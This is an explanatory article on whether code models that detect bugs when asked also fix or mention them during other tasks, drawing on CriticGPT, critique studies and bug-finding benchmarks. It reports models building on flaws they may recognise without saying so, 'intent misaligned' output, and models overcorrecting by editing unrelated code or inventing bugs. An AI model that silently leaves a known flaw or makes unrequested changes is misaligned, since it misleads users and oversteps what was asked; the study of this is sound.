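# Do language models that can find bugs on request also repair them unasked?

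## What it means for a model to notice a bug

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Source code is text, and programmers use these models to finish half-written functions, edit existing files and review each other's changes. A bug is a flaw in code that makes a program do something other than what its author wanted. Models can often find bugs when asked, but most programming involves no such request. A developer may ask for a new feature, or for the rest of a function, when the existing code contains a bug that nobody has mentioned. The model may repair the bug, work around it, mention it or build on top of it, and a good score at finding bugs on request is not enough to predict which it will do.

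### Context and training

A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, made up of the input and whatever the model has written so far. For a simple completion tool, that may be only the lines above the cursor. A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Its context also includes the user's request, the vendor's standing instructions, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. An agent that misses a bug in a file it never opened has failed at search, but the harder question is about bugs in code that is already in its context.

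A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text and adjust its parameters to make the tokens that came next more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the code works. When a training file contains a bug, the model lowers its penalty by predicting what the programmer wrote next, and a programmer who has just made a mistake usually carries on without noticing it.

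*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, says Codex is better understood as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful. It predicts that such a model will continue confused or insecure code in the same way, even if it could write better code. But pretraining also favors correct code. Most published code that adds up a bank balance does so correctly, so the model will assign a low probability to a wrong operator there.

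Developers then train the model further. In instruction tuning, they use requests paired with good answers, so that the most likely continuation of a request becomes an answer to it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A score based on passing tests rewards a working program but not a remark about a flaw. These later stages do not erase the effects of pretraining. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes a tension between the incentives from pretraining and the constraints from later training, which can lead code models to exploit signals in their context in ways that conflict with the intended behaviour.

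Reasoning models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. That text enters the context, so the model can trace how code handles a particular input before it writes any code. The amount of reasoning varies. OpenAI (2025) says that GPT-5-Codex adjusts its reasoning time to the complexity of the task, and an unmentioned bug does not make a request look more complex.

### A running balance with one wrong sign

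A small example from Dinh, Zhao and colleagues' *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) makes the possibilities concrete. A function receives a list of deposits (positive numbers) and withdrawals (negative numbers) for an account that starts at zero. It should return True if the balance ever falls below zero, and False otherwise. The model receives that description and these opening lines, in which the researchers have changed `+=` (add) to `-=` (subtract):

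```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
```

Each deposit now lowers the variable and each withdrawal raises it, so `balance` always holds the true balance with its sign reversed.

The model may continue as if the line were right. It would then naturally test `if balance < 0`, return True if so, and return False after the loop. On the input `[1, 2]`, the true balance is 1 and then 3, so the function should return False, but the finished code computes −1 after the first deposit and returns True. On `[1, 2, -4]`, the true balance is 1, 3 and then −1, so True is correct. The code also returns True, but at the first deposit, two steps before the overdraft, so a test that checked only the result for this input would miss the bug.

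The model may instead compensate for the bug in the lines it adds. If it writes `if balance > 0`, the two reversed signs cancel and the function gives the right answer for every list.

| Finished function | `[1, 2]`, correct answer False | `[1, 2, -4]`, correct answer True |
|---|---|---|
| `-=` kept, test `balance < 0` | −1, returns True (wrong) | −1, returns True (right by accident) |
| `-=` kept, test `balance > 0` | −1, −3, returns False | −1, −3, 1, returns True |
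| line rewritten to `+=`, test `balance < 0` | 1, 3, returns False | 1, 3, −1, returns True |

Most programmers would prefer to rewrite the line, as in the last row. The compensated version works, but anyone who later prints `balance` expecting the balance will get the wrong value. A chat assistant or an agent can edit the given lines, but a pure completion tool cannot. At best, it can write the whole function again underneath, since in Python the later definition replaces the earlier one.

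Finally, the model may report the flaw in a comment or in a message to the user. A report can accompany any of the other outcomes, including the bad one. For example, the model may keep the wrong line, finish the function and add a note that the sign looks odd.

Spontaneous repair means correcting or working around a flaw during another task, without being told that the flaw exists or asked to look for flaws. Compensating and rewriting both count. An unprompted report tells the user about a flaw they did not ask about. On-request detection means finding a flaw after being told to look for one.

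The compensated version shows why Dinh and colleagues speak of a *potential* bug. They start with the opening of a program and a continuation that completes it correctly, then make a small edit to the opening. They call the edit a potential bug if the same continuation now fails. Here, the changed operator breaks the ending with `< 0` but not the one with `> 0`. Whether `-=` is an error therefore depends on the code that follows it and the description above it, and a model has to relate all three to notice the problem.

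### From the flaw to the repair

"Noticing" is a loose word for what happens between a model reading a flawed line and repairing it. At least four things have to go right, and a model can succeed at some of them but fail at others.

To notice a bug, a model must first represent it, meaning that its internal computation differs in a usable way between the wrong line and the right one. Researchers look for such differences with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that, before Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had written a single token, a probe picked up information about whether its code would be correct. Prompt length did not explain the result. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports similar signals in six diffusion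 models, which generate code by repeatedly updating a partly masked text. Both studies examined code that the model itself was producing, so they support only by analogy the claim that models represent flaws somebody else left in the context. Token probabilities give a more direct sign. If a model assigns 0.95 to one operator and 0.01 to the operator actually in the file, the gap shows where the likely bug is.

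A token can be improbable without being wrong, as unusual variable names often are. To recognise `-=` as an error, the model has to connect it with the description and see that deposits should raise the balance but here lower it. A probe may read a signal that the model never connects with the description in this way. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) cautions that recovering information through an external readout does not establish that the model's own remaining computation can decode it. Miglani and colleagues tried to use their signal by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model generated code. They got no dependable improvement, although pushing in the opposite direction made the code worse.

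The model must then judge whether the user wants the bug fixed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, separates failures to carry out an explicit instruction from failures to infer what the developer meant. A model that finishes the balance function with `< 0` has arguably followed the instruction but missed what the user meant. The study would record this only if the developer objected in the conversation, so data of this kind would miss a bug that the agent passed over and the developer never saw.

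The last step is to write a change that works, and models can fail here too. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared buggy and fixed versions of the same code. Models consistently favoured the fixed version by one measure, the probability of the least likely token, but they produced the buggy version much more often when they generated code themselves. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) examined 1,250 failed attempts to adapt code to a new context where parts of it no longer fit. In nearly 60% of them, the model copied the buggy code straight into its output, and in up to 9.65% it fixed the original bug but introduced new ones. These percentages cover only failed attempts, so they don't give the rate across all attempts. We also can't tell from a copied bug whether the model missed the mismatch or noticed it and carried on, because the output would be the same.

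A model can also fix a bug without first identifying it correctly. *RepoDebug* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to find and fix errors in larger code bases, includes cases in which a model names the wrong line or the wrong type of error and still writes the correct fix. A model might likewise write `balance += op` because nearly everyone writes it that way, without recognizing the bug at all.

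### From success on request to repair unasked

The inference under test is that if a model finds a bug when asked, it is able to recognize that bug. It will therefore repair the bug, or at least mention it, when the same bug appears in code the model has to complete or edit.

It is reasonable to expect a model that can find a bug on request to also repair it unasked. The parameters are the same in both situations, the flawed line is in the context both times, and a working balance function requires dealing with the operator anyway. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) comes close to stating the underlying assumption when it says, drawing on earlier work, that "a flaw-aware model would logically not produce faulty output in the first place". The paper uses this as a reason to expect that models would struggle to criticise their own answers, since a model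 that made a mistake was presumably unaware of it. That inference holds only if models always correct the flaws they are aware of. The paper's benchmark cannot test this because it always prompts the model to look for flaws.

The Codex paper counts a model as capable of a task if prompting or a little extra training can get the model to do it, or if the model succeeds at another task that requires it. It calls a model "intent misaligned" when the model produces one output where the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can distinguish the situations that call for each. By these definitions, finding a bug on request is good evidence of a capability, but it doesn't show how the model will use that capability. The paper also gives another possible reason a model might write bad code after flawed input. The input might be so unfamiliar that the model can't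 write good code after it. The paper considers this unlikely to matter much, because the public code used for training contains plenty of poor code.

The inference is shaky because the request itself gives the model so much help. The *RepoDebug* prompt asks whether the code contains an error, of which type, on which line, and what the line should be. This raises the possibility of an error, makes the search for one the whole task, and makes clear that the user wants the result. Without the question, the model may use its computation to predict the next line and never work out what `-=` does to `[1, 2]`. It may treat the operator as a quirk of this user's style, or assume that it should only append lines. Or the ending `if balance < 0` may be so common in functions of this kind that the model writes it anyway.

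Only the last two are cases where the model recognised the bug and left it in place. In the others, the model didn't recognise the bug, and its ability to detect it depended on being asked. A standing instruction to check the given code might therefore help a model that never looked for bugs but do little for one that looked and deferred.

### When leaving a flaw alone is right

Sometimes the right choice is to change nothing. If `operations` held charges recorded as positive numbers, `-=` would be correct and the "repair" would break the function. The same would be true if another part of the program reversed the signs before calling it. Developers also keep broken code on purpose, to reproduce a fault for a bug report or to set an exercise for students. And a developer who asks only to rename a variable expects to review only that change, so every unrequested edit gives them more to check.

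*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". According to the document, a user who asks for one fix probably wants the code as a whole to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them.

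OpenAI's instructions for its Codex agent lean further towards restraint. According to *Codex CLI*, a third-party summary of them, the agent is not responsible for unrelated bugs unless the user requests a fix. The same guidelines rule out inline comments unless the user explicitly asks for them, so the agent can't otherwise use a comment to report a bug. A copy of a Codex prompt on the site Tech Dev Notes, however, makes bugs and risks the first priority when the user asks for a "review". If an agent under such instructions doesn't mention a bug in a neighbouring function, that is poor evidence about what the model can detect. Under OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, models should use good judgement in situations that instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent. All of these texts describe what the companies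 want, and experiments are needed to measure how often the models comply.

The balance function is an easier case than most because the user has described what it should do and the wrong operator prevents it, so the flaw lies inside the task. Counting a model's silence about the flaw as failure is reasonable there, but harder to justify when the flaw is in code that the user did not ask the model to touch.

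### Recall, precision and where the bug came from

Researchers score bug-finding by recall, the share of known bugs that the model found, and precision, the share of its reported bugs that count as correct under the study's standard. If a program contains ten known bugs and a model files twenty reports, eight that each identify a different known bug and twelve that are wrong, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. Either figure alone can mislead, since a model that flags all four given lines of `below_zero` has 100% recall but only 25% precision.

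False alarms do more harm when nobody has asked for a search. A wrong report on request wastes some of the reader's time, but a model that acts unasked on the same wrong belief changes working code. *RepoDebug* describes a tendency to overcorrect, in which models edit parts of the code unrelated to the error.

Both ratios depend on how the bugs got into the code. A planted bug is a flaw that researchers deliberately put into working code, like the changed operator above, so they know where and what it is and can compute recall exactly. A natural bug is one that a programmer or a model introduced without meaning to. Nobody has a complete list of natural bugs, so recall covers only the ones people have already found, and a correct report of an undiscovered one may count as a false alarm unless somebody checks it. However, planted bugs tend to be easier to spot. Dinh and colleagues used gaps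 in token probability to locate the buggy line, and found it about 82% of the time for planted operator changes and about 53% of the time for natural mistakes from programming contests, where the flaw might be spread over several tokens or mixed in with harmless edits.

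## Models trained to find planted bugs

Before OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code, it trained models to find faults in summaries. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, wanted to help the people who rate a model's answers during training. If those people overlook a kind of mistake, they still rate the flawed answer highly, and the model may learn to make that mistake more often. A critic model, which writes criticism of a given answer, could show them what they missed.

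### Recognising a bad answer and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues worked mainly on topic-based summaries and used no tasks involving code. In a topic-based summary, a model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrects this to a video game. They also used four synthetic problems whose answers a program can check: adding six-digit numbers, putting words in alphabetical order, answering multiple-choice questions about a text, and finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

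Each model learned three tasks. In generation, it answers a question. In discrimination, it predicts, "Yes" or "No", whether a given answer to a question has a flaw. In critique, it describes a specific flaw. The same parameters did all three tasks, so a weakness in critique could not be due to the critic being a less capable model than the generator.

A summary, a probability and a written criticism can't be scored on the same scale, so the researchers compared the abilities by the quality of the answers each one produced. To measure generation, they took the average quality of a single answer. To measure discrimination, they had the model write two answers to the same question and kept the one that the discriminator rated less likely to be flawed. To measure critique, they again chose between two answers, this time using the model's critiques. A person (or, on the synthetic problems, a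 program) judged whether each critique was valid and how severe a flaw it described. For example, if choosing with the discriminator raises quality by ten points over a single answer and choosing with critiques raises it by six, then the generator-discriminator gap is ten, the generator-critique gap is six, and discrimination leads critique by four.

Choosing an answer by discrimination or by critique beat taking a single answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. Discrimination did better than critique on summaries and on the logical conditions, while critique did better on addition and on the reading questions. Discrimination's lead on summaries was about the same for small and large models. OpenAI concluded in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that its models knew about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

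It may be too strong to say that a model "knew" of a flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise a particular contractor's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have faults, without identifying a specific fault. A discriminator for code could likewise learn that untidy formatting goes with bugs. It would then classify many buggy files correctly without providing anything that helps repair them. There is also a small bias the other way, because a person discards invalid critiques, so a model can gain by guessing at flaws it is unsure of.

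Even if the gap is real, it is between two answers to a direct question. The prompt asks whether there are any critiques of the answer, and the model writes its critique with the word "Yes" already in its context, even if the answer is perfect. A model that fails to describe a flaw under these conditions seems unlikely to mention it in the middle of other work.

Saunders and colleagues also address a worry that Luo and colleagues later raised, that a model which understood its own flaws would have avoided them. They answer that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, much as checking a solution is easier than finding one. Consistent with this, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, yet they also wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries. The larger models could then use a good critique to improve the summary, but the small ones could not. The researchers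 requested the summary, the critique and the revision in separate steps.

One part of the study used planted flaws, as later work on code did. Contractors wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and recorded what it was. Other contractors found the recorded flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques from the model. Because the flaw was recorded, the researchers could count how often people found it without having to trust the model's critiques or the judgment of someone those critiques might have persuaded.

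### From a planted bug to a trained critic

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a code critic called CriticGPT in this way. It is a GPT-4-family model that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model) as the versions of ChatGPT in the study. Given a user's question and an answer, it writes a list of comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer. Almost all the questions and answers came from OpenAI's training pipeline for ChatGPT. The researchers selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each.

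Most of the work went into planting bugs. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, edited a subtle bug into it, and described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's work. McAleese and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a function that makes a list of n lists:

```python
# before the edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# after the edit
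def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

For n = 3, both versions return `[[], [], []]`, so a quick test that prints the fresh result would pass. They differ only when a caller changes one of the inner lists. Appending 7 to the first gives `[[7], [], []]` in the original but `[[7], [7], [7]]` in the edited version, because the edited version holds three references to a single list.

The contractors also tested each bug on a critic model. They were told to keep a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, and otherwise to plant a trickier one. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and themselves to find. They replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so some bugs were tested against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

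The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor judged on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each critique included the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem. They also rated each critique's overall quality relative to the others. Knowing the bug made the comparison easier, and raters agreed more often about whether a critique included a specified bug than about its other qualities.

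A second network, the reward model, then learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. The critic learned from the reward model's scores through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the model. Every prompt at this stage was a request for a critique.

### The search for a final critique

CriticGPT uses a search, which McAleese and colleagues call Force Sampling Beam Search, to control how many problems it raises, rather than returning the first critique it writes.

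The search starts with an empty critique and adds the marker that opens a quotation from the code, so the critic has to quote a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four continuations, and the reward model picks the best two. In each of the next three rounds, the search adds another opening marker to both of the chosen critiques, the critic writes four continuations of each, and the reward model again picks the best two. The first round produces 4 candidates and each later round produces 8, for a total of 4 + 3 × 8 = 28.

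All 28 compete at the end, including the short ones from early rounds. The winner is the critique with the highest value of

*reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.*

Suppose one candidate critique scores 1.0 with two quoted passages and another scores 0.7 with four. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique ranks first. Raising the modifier to 0.2 changes the totals to 1.4 and 1.5, and the longer one ranks first. A higher modifier therefore increases recall but lowers precision somewhat, and changing it doesn't require retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave between two and five quoted passages on average, and used the one with about four for most results.

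In this search, the forced opening also prevents the critic from returning an empty review, because every candidate starts by quoting something to criticize.

### What the critic caught

The human reviewers in the comparison came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time.

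Both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique caught many more planted bugs than these contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. McAleese and colleagues plot the catch rates as bars without giving exact values. They attribute the contractors' lower catch rate first to shorter reviews with fewer comments, then to gaps in knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of some of the bugs. The first reason makes the comparison a little less impressive, since a reviewer who makes more claims has more chances to identify the planted bug.

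ChatGPT's result is arguably better evidence than CriticGPT's of what a model can do with its existing knowledge. ChatGPT had no special training as a critic and only had to be asked to find bugs, yet it outperformed paid reviewers.

Training as a critic still helped a good deal. The researchers trained models of different sizes and compared how often each missed a planted bug. They estimated, by what they call a naive extrapolation, that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT ran without the search. The base model may already have had much of the necessary knowledge, and critic training may have taught it to use that knowledge to find bugs. But the models were tested on the same sort of bugs they were trained on, so some of the advantage could come from familiarity with what contractors tend to plant.

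Natural bugs are the better test of that. For these, the researchers used ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear error. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons, against more than 80% on planted bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that they also preferred CriticGPT's critique to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons. These percentages don't measure how often CriticGPT finds the bug, because a critique can also win when the other one is padded with trivial complaints.

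In the last experiment, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic, without the search, over a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not about programming. When the critic raised a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors re-rated answers without critiques, they lowered the rating by a similar amount in only 6% of cases.

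The two percentages have different bases. The 24% covers only answers where the critic had raised a problem, so it does not mean that a quarter of the supposedly flawless answers were bad. Reading the critique might also have led some contractors to give a lower rating. Still, the experiment found hundreds of errors that a person had missed, in answers where nobody had planted any. This is the part of the study closest to ordinary work, although the critic was still instructed to criticise.

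### False alarms

In one of the paper's sample CriticGPT reviews, a user had asked for a function that opens files but refuses access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path starts with the text `/safedir`. CriticGPT's review correctly pointed out that somebody could get around this by giving another directory a similar name, since `/safedir_old/passwords` also starts with `/safedir`. The review also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, and for printing error messages that could expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues comment that the critic overstated the severity of these other issues. In a second sample, about encryption, they say that at least one of CriticGPT's comments describes a bug that does not exist.

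CriticGPT and ChatGPT both produced nitpicks and imaginary bugs much more often than the human reviewers. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but the researchers still call its absolute rate "quite high". They also found that models which invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones, so a high catch rate partly reflects a tendency to flag more code as buggy.

Contractors working with CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than it did alone and wrote more complete reviews than contractors working without it, though their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They received CriticGPT's comments as a draft, which they could edit, cut or extend. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. On natural bugs, a second contractor preferred the team's review to one by an unaided contractor in 60% of comparisons.

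When a model edits code unasked, nobody does this filtering before the edit. If CriticGPT had acted on its complaint about read-only access, it would have let the function write files, which the user never requested.

### Planted and natural bugs as test material

CriticGPT's training depended on planted bugs, which gave raters known errors to check critiques against. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unmodified code, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that without a known bug to look for, raters disagreed more about which critique was better, which made the reward model worse. This evidence is weaker than that for the main results because GPT-4 judged the critiques in place of people, and the researchers chose not to follow up with human ratings.

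Planted and natural bugs also differ in how hard they are to find. Dinh and colleagues found it easier to locate a planted operator change than a natural mistake. In the CriticGPT study, human reviewers found the planted bugs harder, and those bugs were also more severe on average. Both results make sense because Dinh and colleagues only flipped one operator, while OpenAI's contractors were trying to get their bugs past a critic. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study were all errors that someone had already noticed, so they don't include the bugs people miss, which a programmer would most want a model to catch.

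The drop from over 80% to 63% may therefore mean that CriticGPT is worse at natural bugs than at the kind it trained on, or that the human reviews it competed with were better because these bugs were easier for people. There is some direct evidence for the first explanation. Without the search, CriticGPT compared better with ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and the researchers say it learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. On natural bugs, it could even be less complete than the production version of ChatGPT. But that version had more training, and CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a ChatGPT with a similar amount.

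The critic did badly on a harder test with natural bugs. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked contractors to pick the correct one within twenty minutes without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The researchers suggest this was because ChatGPT had needed a very large number of attempts to solve such problems at all, while the critic got only one attempt to find the fault. The critic was also an early version and did not use the search. A better critic with more attempts might still have helped, but the result shows that success on planted bugs was far from a general ability to tell working code from broken code.

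All of this code was short. The edited answers averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% had no more than 660. The critic could not open other files or search a repository, and the study did not cover bugs spread over many lines. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, who built a later code reviewer at OpenAI, write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical deployment.

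### A critic that always receives the question

CriticGPT only detects bugs on request. Its training prompts ask for criticism, the reward model scores it on criticism, and the search makes it begin by quoting a suspect passage. All the code in its two test sets has a known bug, planted in one set and natural in the other. McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority of the training data came from the bug-planting procedure. The token counts in their appendix imply a more even split, with about 7,300 edited answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, and some of the unmodified answers would have had natural bugs.

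A critic that works where bugs are common has good reason to assume that something is wrong, but the same assumption makes its reports less reliable where bugs are rare. Suppose a critic flags 80% of buggy snippets and 30% of sound ones. If 50 of 100 snippets are buggy, it flags 40 correctly and 15 wrongly, for a precision of 73%. If only 10 are buggy, it flags 8 correctly and 27 wrongly, and its precision falls to 23%, even though it is equally able to tell good code from bad. A model that completes functions or edits files is probably closer to the second case, so it should require stronger evidence before changing a line. It would then leave unrepaired some bugs that CriticGPT reports on request.

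The way a model is asked also affects how much it appears to know. Saunders and colleagues had found that models were better at discrimination than critique on summaries. To follow this up, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to predict whether somebody had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The critics had an advantage because they could raise several problems and needed only one to be the planted bug, whereas the discriminator had to give a single verdict. Even so, anyone who judged these models by the discriminator alone would have concluded that they could not detect those bugs. Similarly, a model that builds on a flawed line without comment may still be able to detect the flaw.

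The closest thing to a comparison between finding bugs and avoiding them comes from the natural bugs, which ChatGPT made while trying to answer users' questions. A model from the same family could then criticise that code well enough to beat human reviewers in most comparisons. This fits the view of Saunders and colleagues that errors are easier to recognise than to avoid, and gives reason to doubt that a model that can find a bug would never write it. But the two models were trained differently, and the critic is given a finished answer, whereas the writer had to generate each token before the rest of the program existed.

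McAleese and colleagues did not ask a model to write another function that uses the edited `n_lists`. To do that well without a description of the bug or a request for a review, the model would have to consider what happens when a caller changes one of the inner lists. They also did not use the critiques to help train a code-writing model. They assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, models trained on their ratings will write better code, and they acknowledge that critics might introduce their own biases into those ratings.

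## Benchmarks that ask for the bug in a given piece of code

CriticGPT's test sets contained only code with a known bug, so they couldn't measure how often it would report bugs in correct code. Many later benchmarks also include correct code, but they differ in the kind of answer they require. The score a model would get without reading the code also differs, so 80% on one kind of test can't be compared with 80% on another.

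| Answer required | What counts as success | Score without reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on one program | The verdict matches the program's true status | Always answering "buggy" catches every bug and rejects every sound program |
| Choice between two programs | The model picks the one that works | 50% |
| Ranked list of lines | A faulty line is among the first k | About k in 36, for a 36-line program with one faulty line |
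| Written critique | A person or another model agrees that it describes the real bug | Depends on the judge |

### A verdict on one program

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The two modules in a pair share a specification, but one passes its simulation tests and the other fails them. In 97 pairs, the bug is natural, meaning that a model introduced it while trying to write the module. Engineers planted the bug in the other 17. The reviewing model receives the specification and only one of the two modules. It can't run anything, and it answers "correct" or "buggy" (or abstains) with a short reason.

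Mahmud reports two error rates. False acceptance is the share of buggy modules the model calls correct, and false rejection is the share of correct modules it calls buggy. Pair accuracy is the share of designs for which the model judges both modules correctly. A model that called every module buggy would have no false acceptances, but its pair accuracy would be zero.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Pair accuracy |
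|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

GPT-4.1 missed slightly fewer bugs than Haiku 5.5, but it also rejected more than half of the correct modules. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so they differ mainly in how often they reject correct modules. Mahmud read the rejections and found that the models often misapplied rules of the language or imposed requirements that were not in the specification.

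Natural bugs were again harder than planted ones. Mahmud also had versions of 42 of the designs with a bug planted by changing one operator. The twelve models together missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 attempts and the planted one in 9 of 504. A model's own mistake may be harder to spot because it sits in code that the model generated to look right.

### A choice between two programs

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show the model two programs at once and ask it to choose the correct one. They took 1,055 programming-contest problems, had several strong models write solutions, and ran the problems' tests on them. From these they made 2,103 pairs, each with one solution that passed every test and one that failed. Another 2,409 pairs contain two attempts to repair the same broken program, and 840 contain two test cases, only one of which gives the right expected output.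 They prompt general-purpose models to write their own answer first and then choose, with no ties allowed. They run each pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 82.1% over the three tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 79.9%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 59.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 54.8%, not far above guessing. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% on the hard code-generation pairs, but this is low partly because the researchers defined difficulty by how many of the top models misjudged a pair.

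Picking the correct program from a pair is easier in one respect than judging a single program, because the model can rely on exactly one being correct and the differences between the two suggest where to look. GPT-4.1 judged both of Mahmud's modules correctly on 40% of designs when given them separately. When given both together, it picked the correct one, whichever came first, on 62% of designs.

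Jiang and colleagues also had models score each program separately from 1 to 5, and about half of the pairs ended in a tie. Qwen3-14B gave the working program the higher score in 45.5% of pairs and the lower score in 7.6%. With ties broken at random, it would be right about 69% of the time, close to the 72% it achieved when choosing directly between the two programs. For this model, most of the apparent weakness came from a scale too coarse to separate two similar programs. Separate scoring is closer to ordinary work, because a developer with a single file has no working version to compare it with.

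### The line that is wrong

Bug localization requires the model to identify where the bug is. Usually the model ranks the lines from most to least suspicious, and top-k accuracy is the share of programs in which a faulty line appears among the first k. Suppose a model is tested on four programs. It ranks the faulty line first in one program, third in another and sixth in another, and leaves it out in the last. Its top-1 accuracy is 25%, and its top-3 and top-5 accuracy are both 50%.

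Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on the kind of programs beginners write. On 503 C programs averaging 36 lines, OpenAI's o3 ranked 99 faults first and 291 in its top five, equivalent to 20% and 58% of the programs. Five lines picked at random would include a given faulty line about 14% of the time. On 503 Java programs from a different contest site, o3 ranked 62% first and 81% in its top five.

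Some bugs cover several lines, so *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (Xiao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an exact match, where the model names all the buggy lines, from a partial match, where it finds only some of them. The models in the study often achieved only partial matches.

The largest of these tests is in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (Haroon, Khan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 1,307 Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines and planted one of four simple faults in each: a loop bound off by one, a misplaced return, a swapped "and" or "or", or a swapped arithmetic operator. The model received the program and a description of what it should do, and had one guess at the number of the faulty line. The researchers dropped any case that none of their ten models solved, because the description might have been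 too vague.

Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only about a third of the swapped arithmetic operators in both Python and Java. The `-=` in the running-balance function is a bug of this kind. The model did better on off-by-one errors, finding 45% in Python and 83% in Java. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last, though the researchers had planted faults in all four quarters.

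These scores are much lower than those on Mahmud's modules, partly because the models are older and had to give a line number rather than just a verdict. Length probably matters too, since the programs in this test averaged about 250 lines, compared with 29 for the Verilog modules. A model that reliably finds bugs in short functions may still miss the same bugs in a long file.

### A written critique

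Researchers can score a critique without checking its analysis. Luo and colleagues, for example, had models write an analysis followed by a verdict, and scored only the verdict. A model can then get credit for rejecting a buggy program even if its reason is unrelated to the bug.

Mahmud measured how often models correctly call code buggy but give the wrong reason. Two language models compared the explanation for each of the 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts with the real defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models marked as false. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The exceptions came mostly from models that flag a lot of code as buggy. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but explained only 41% of them correctly.

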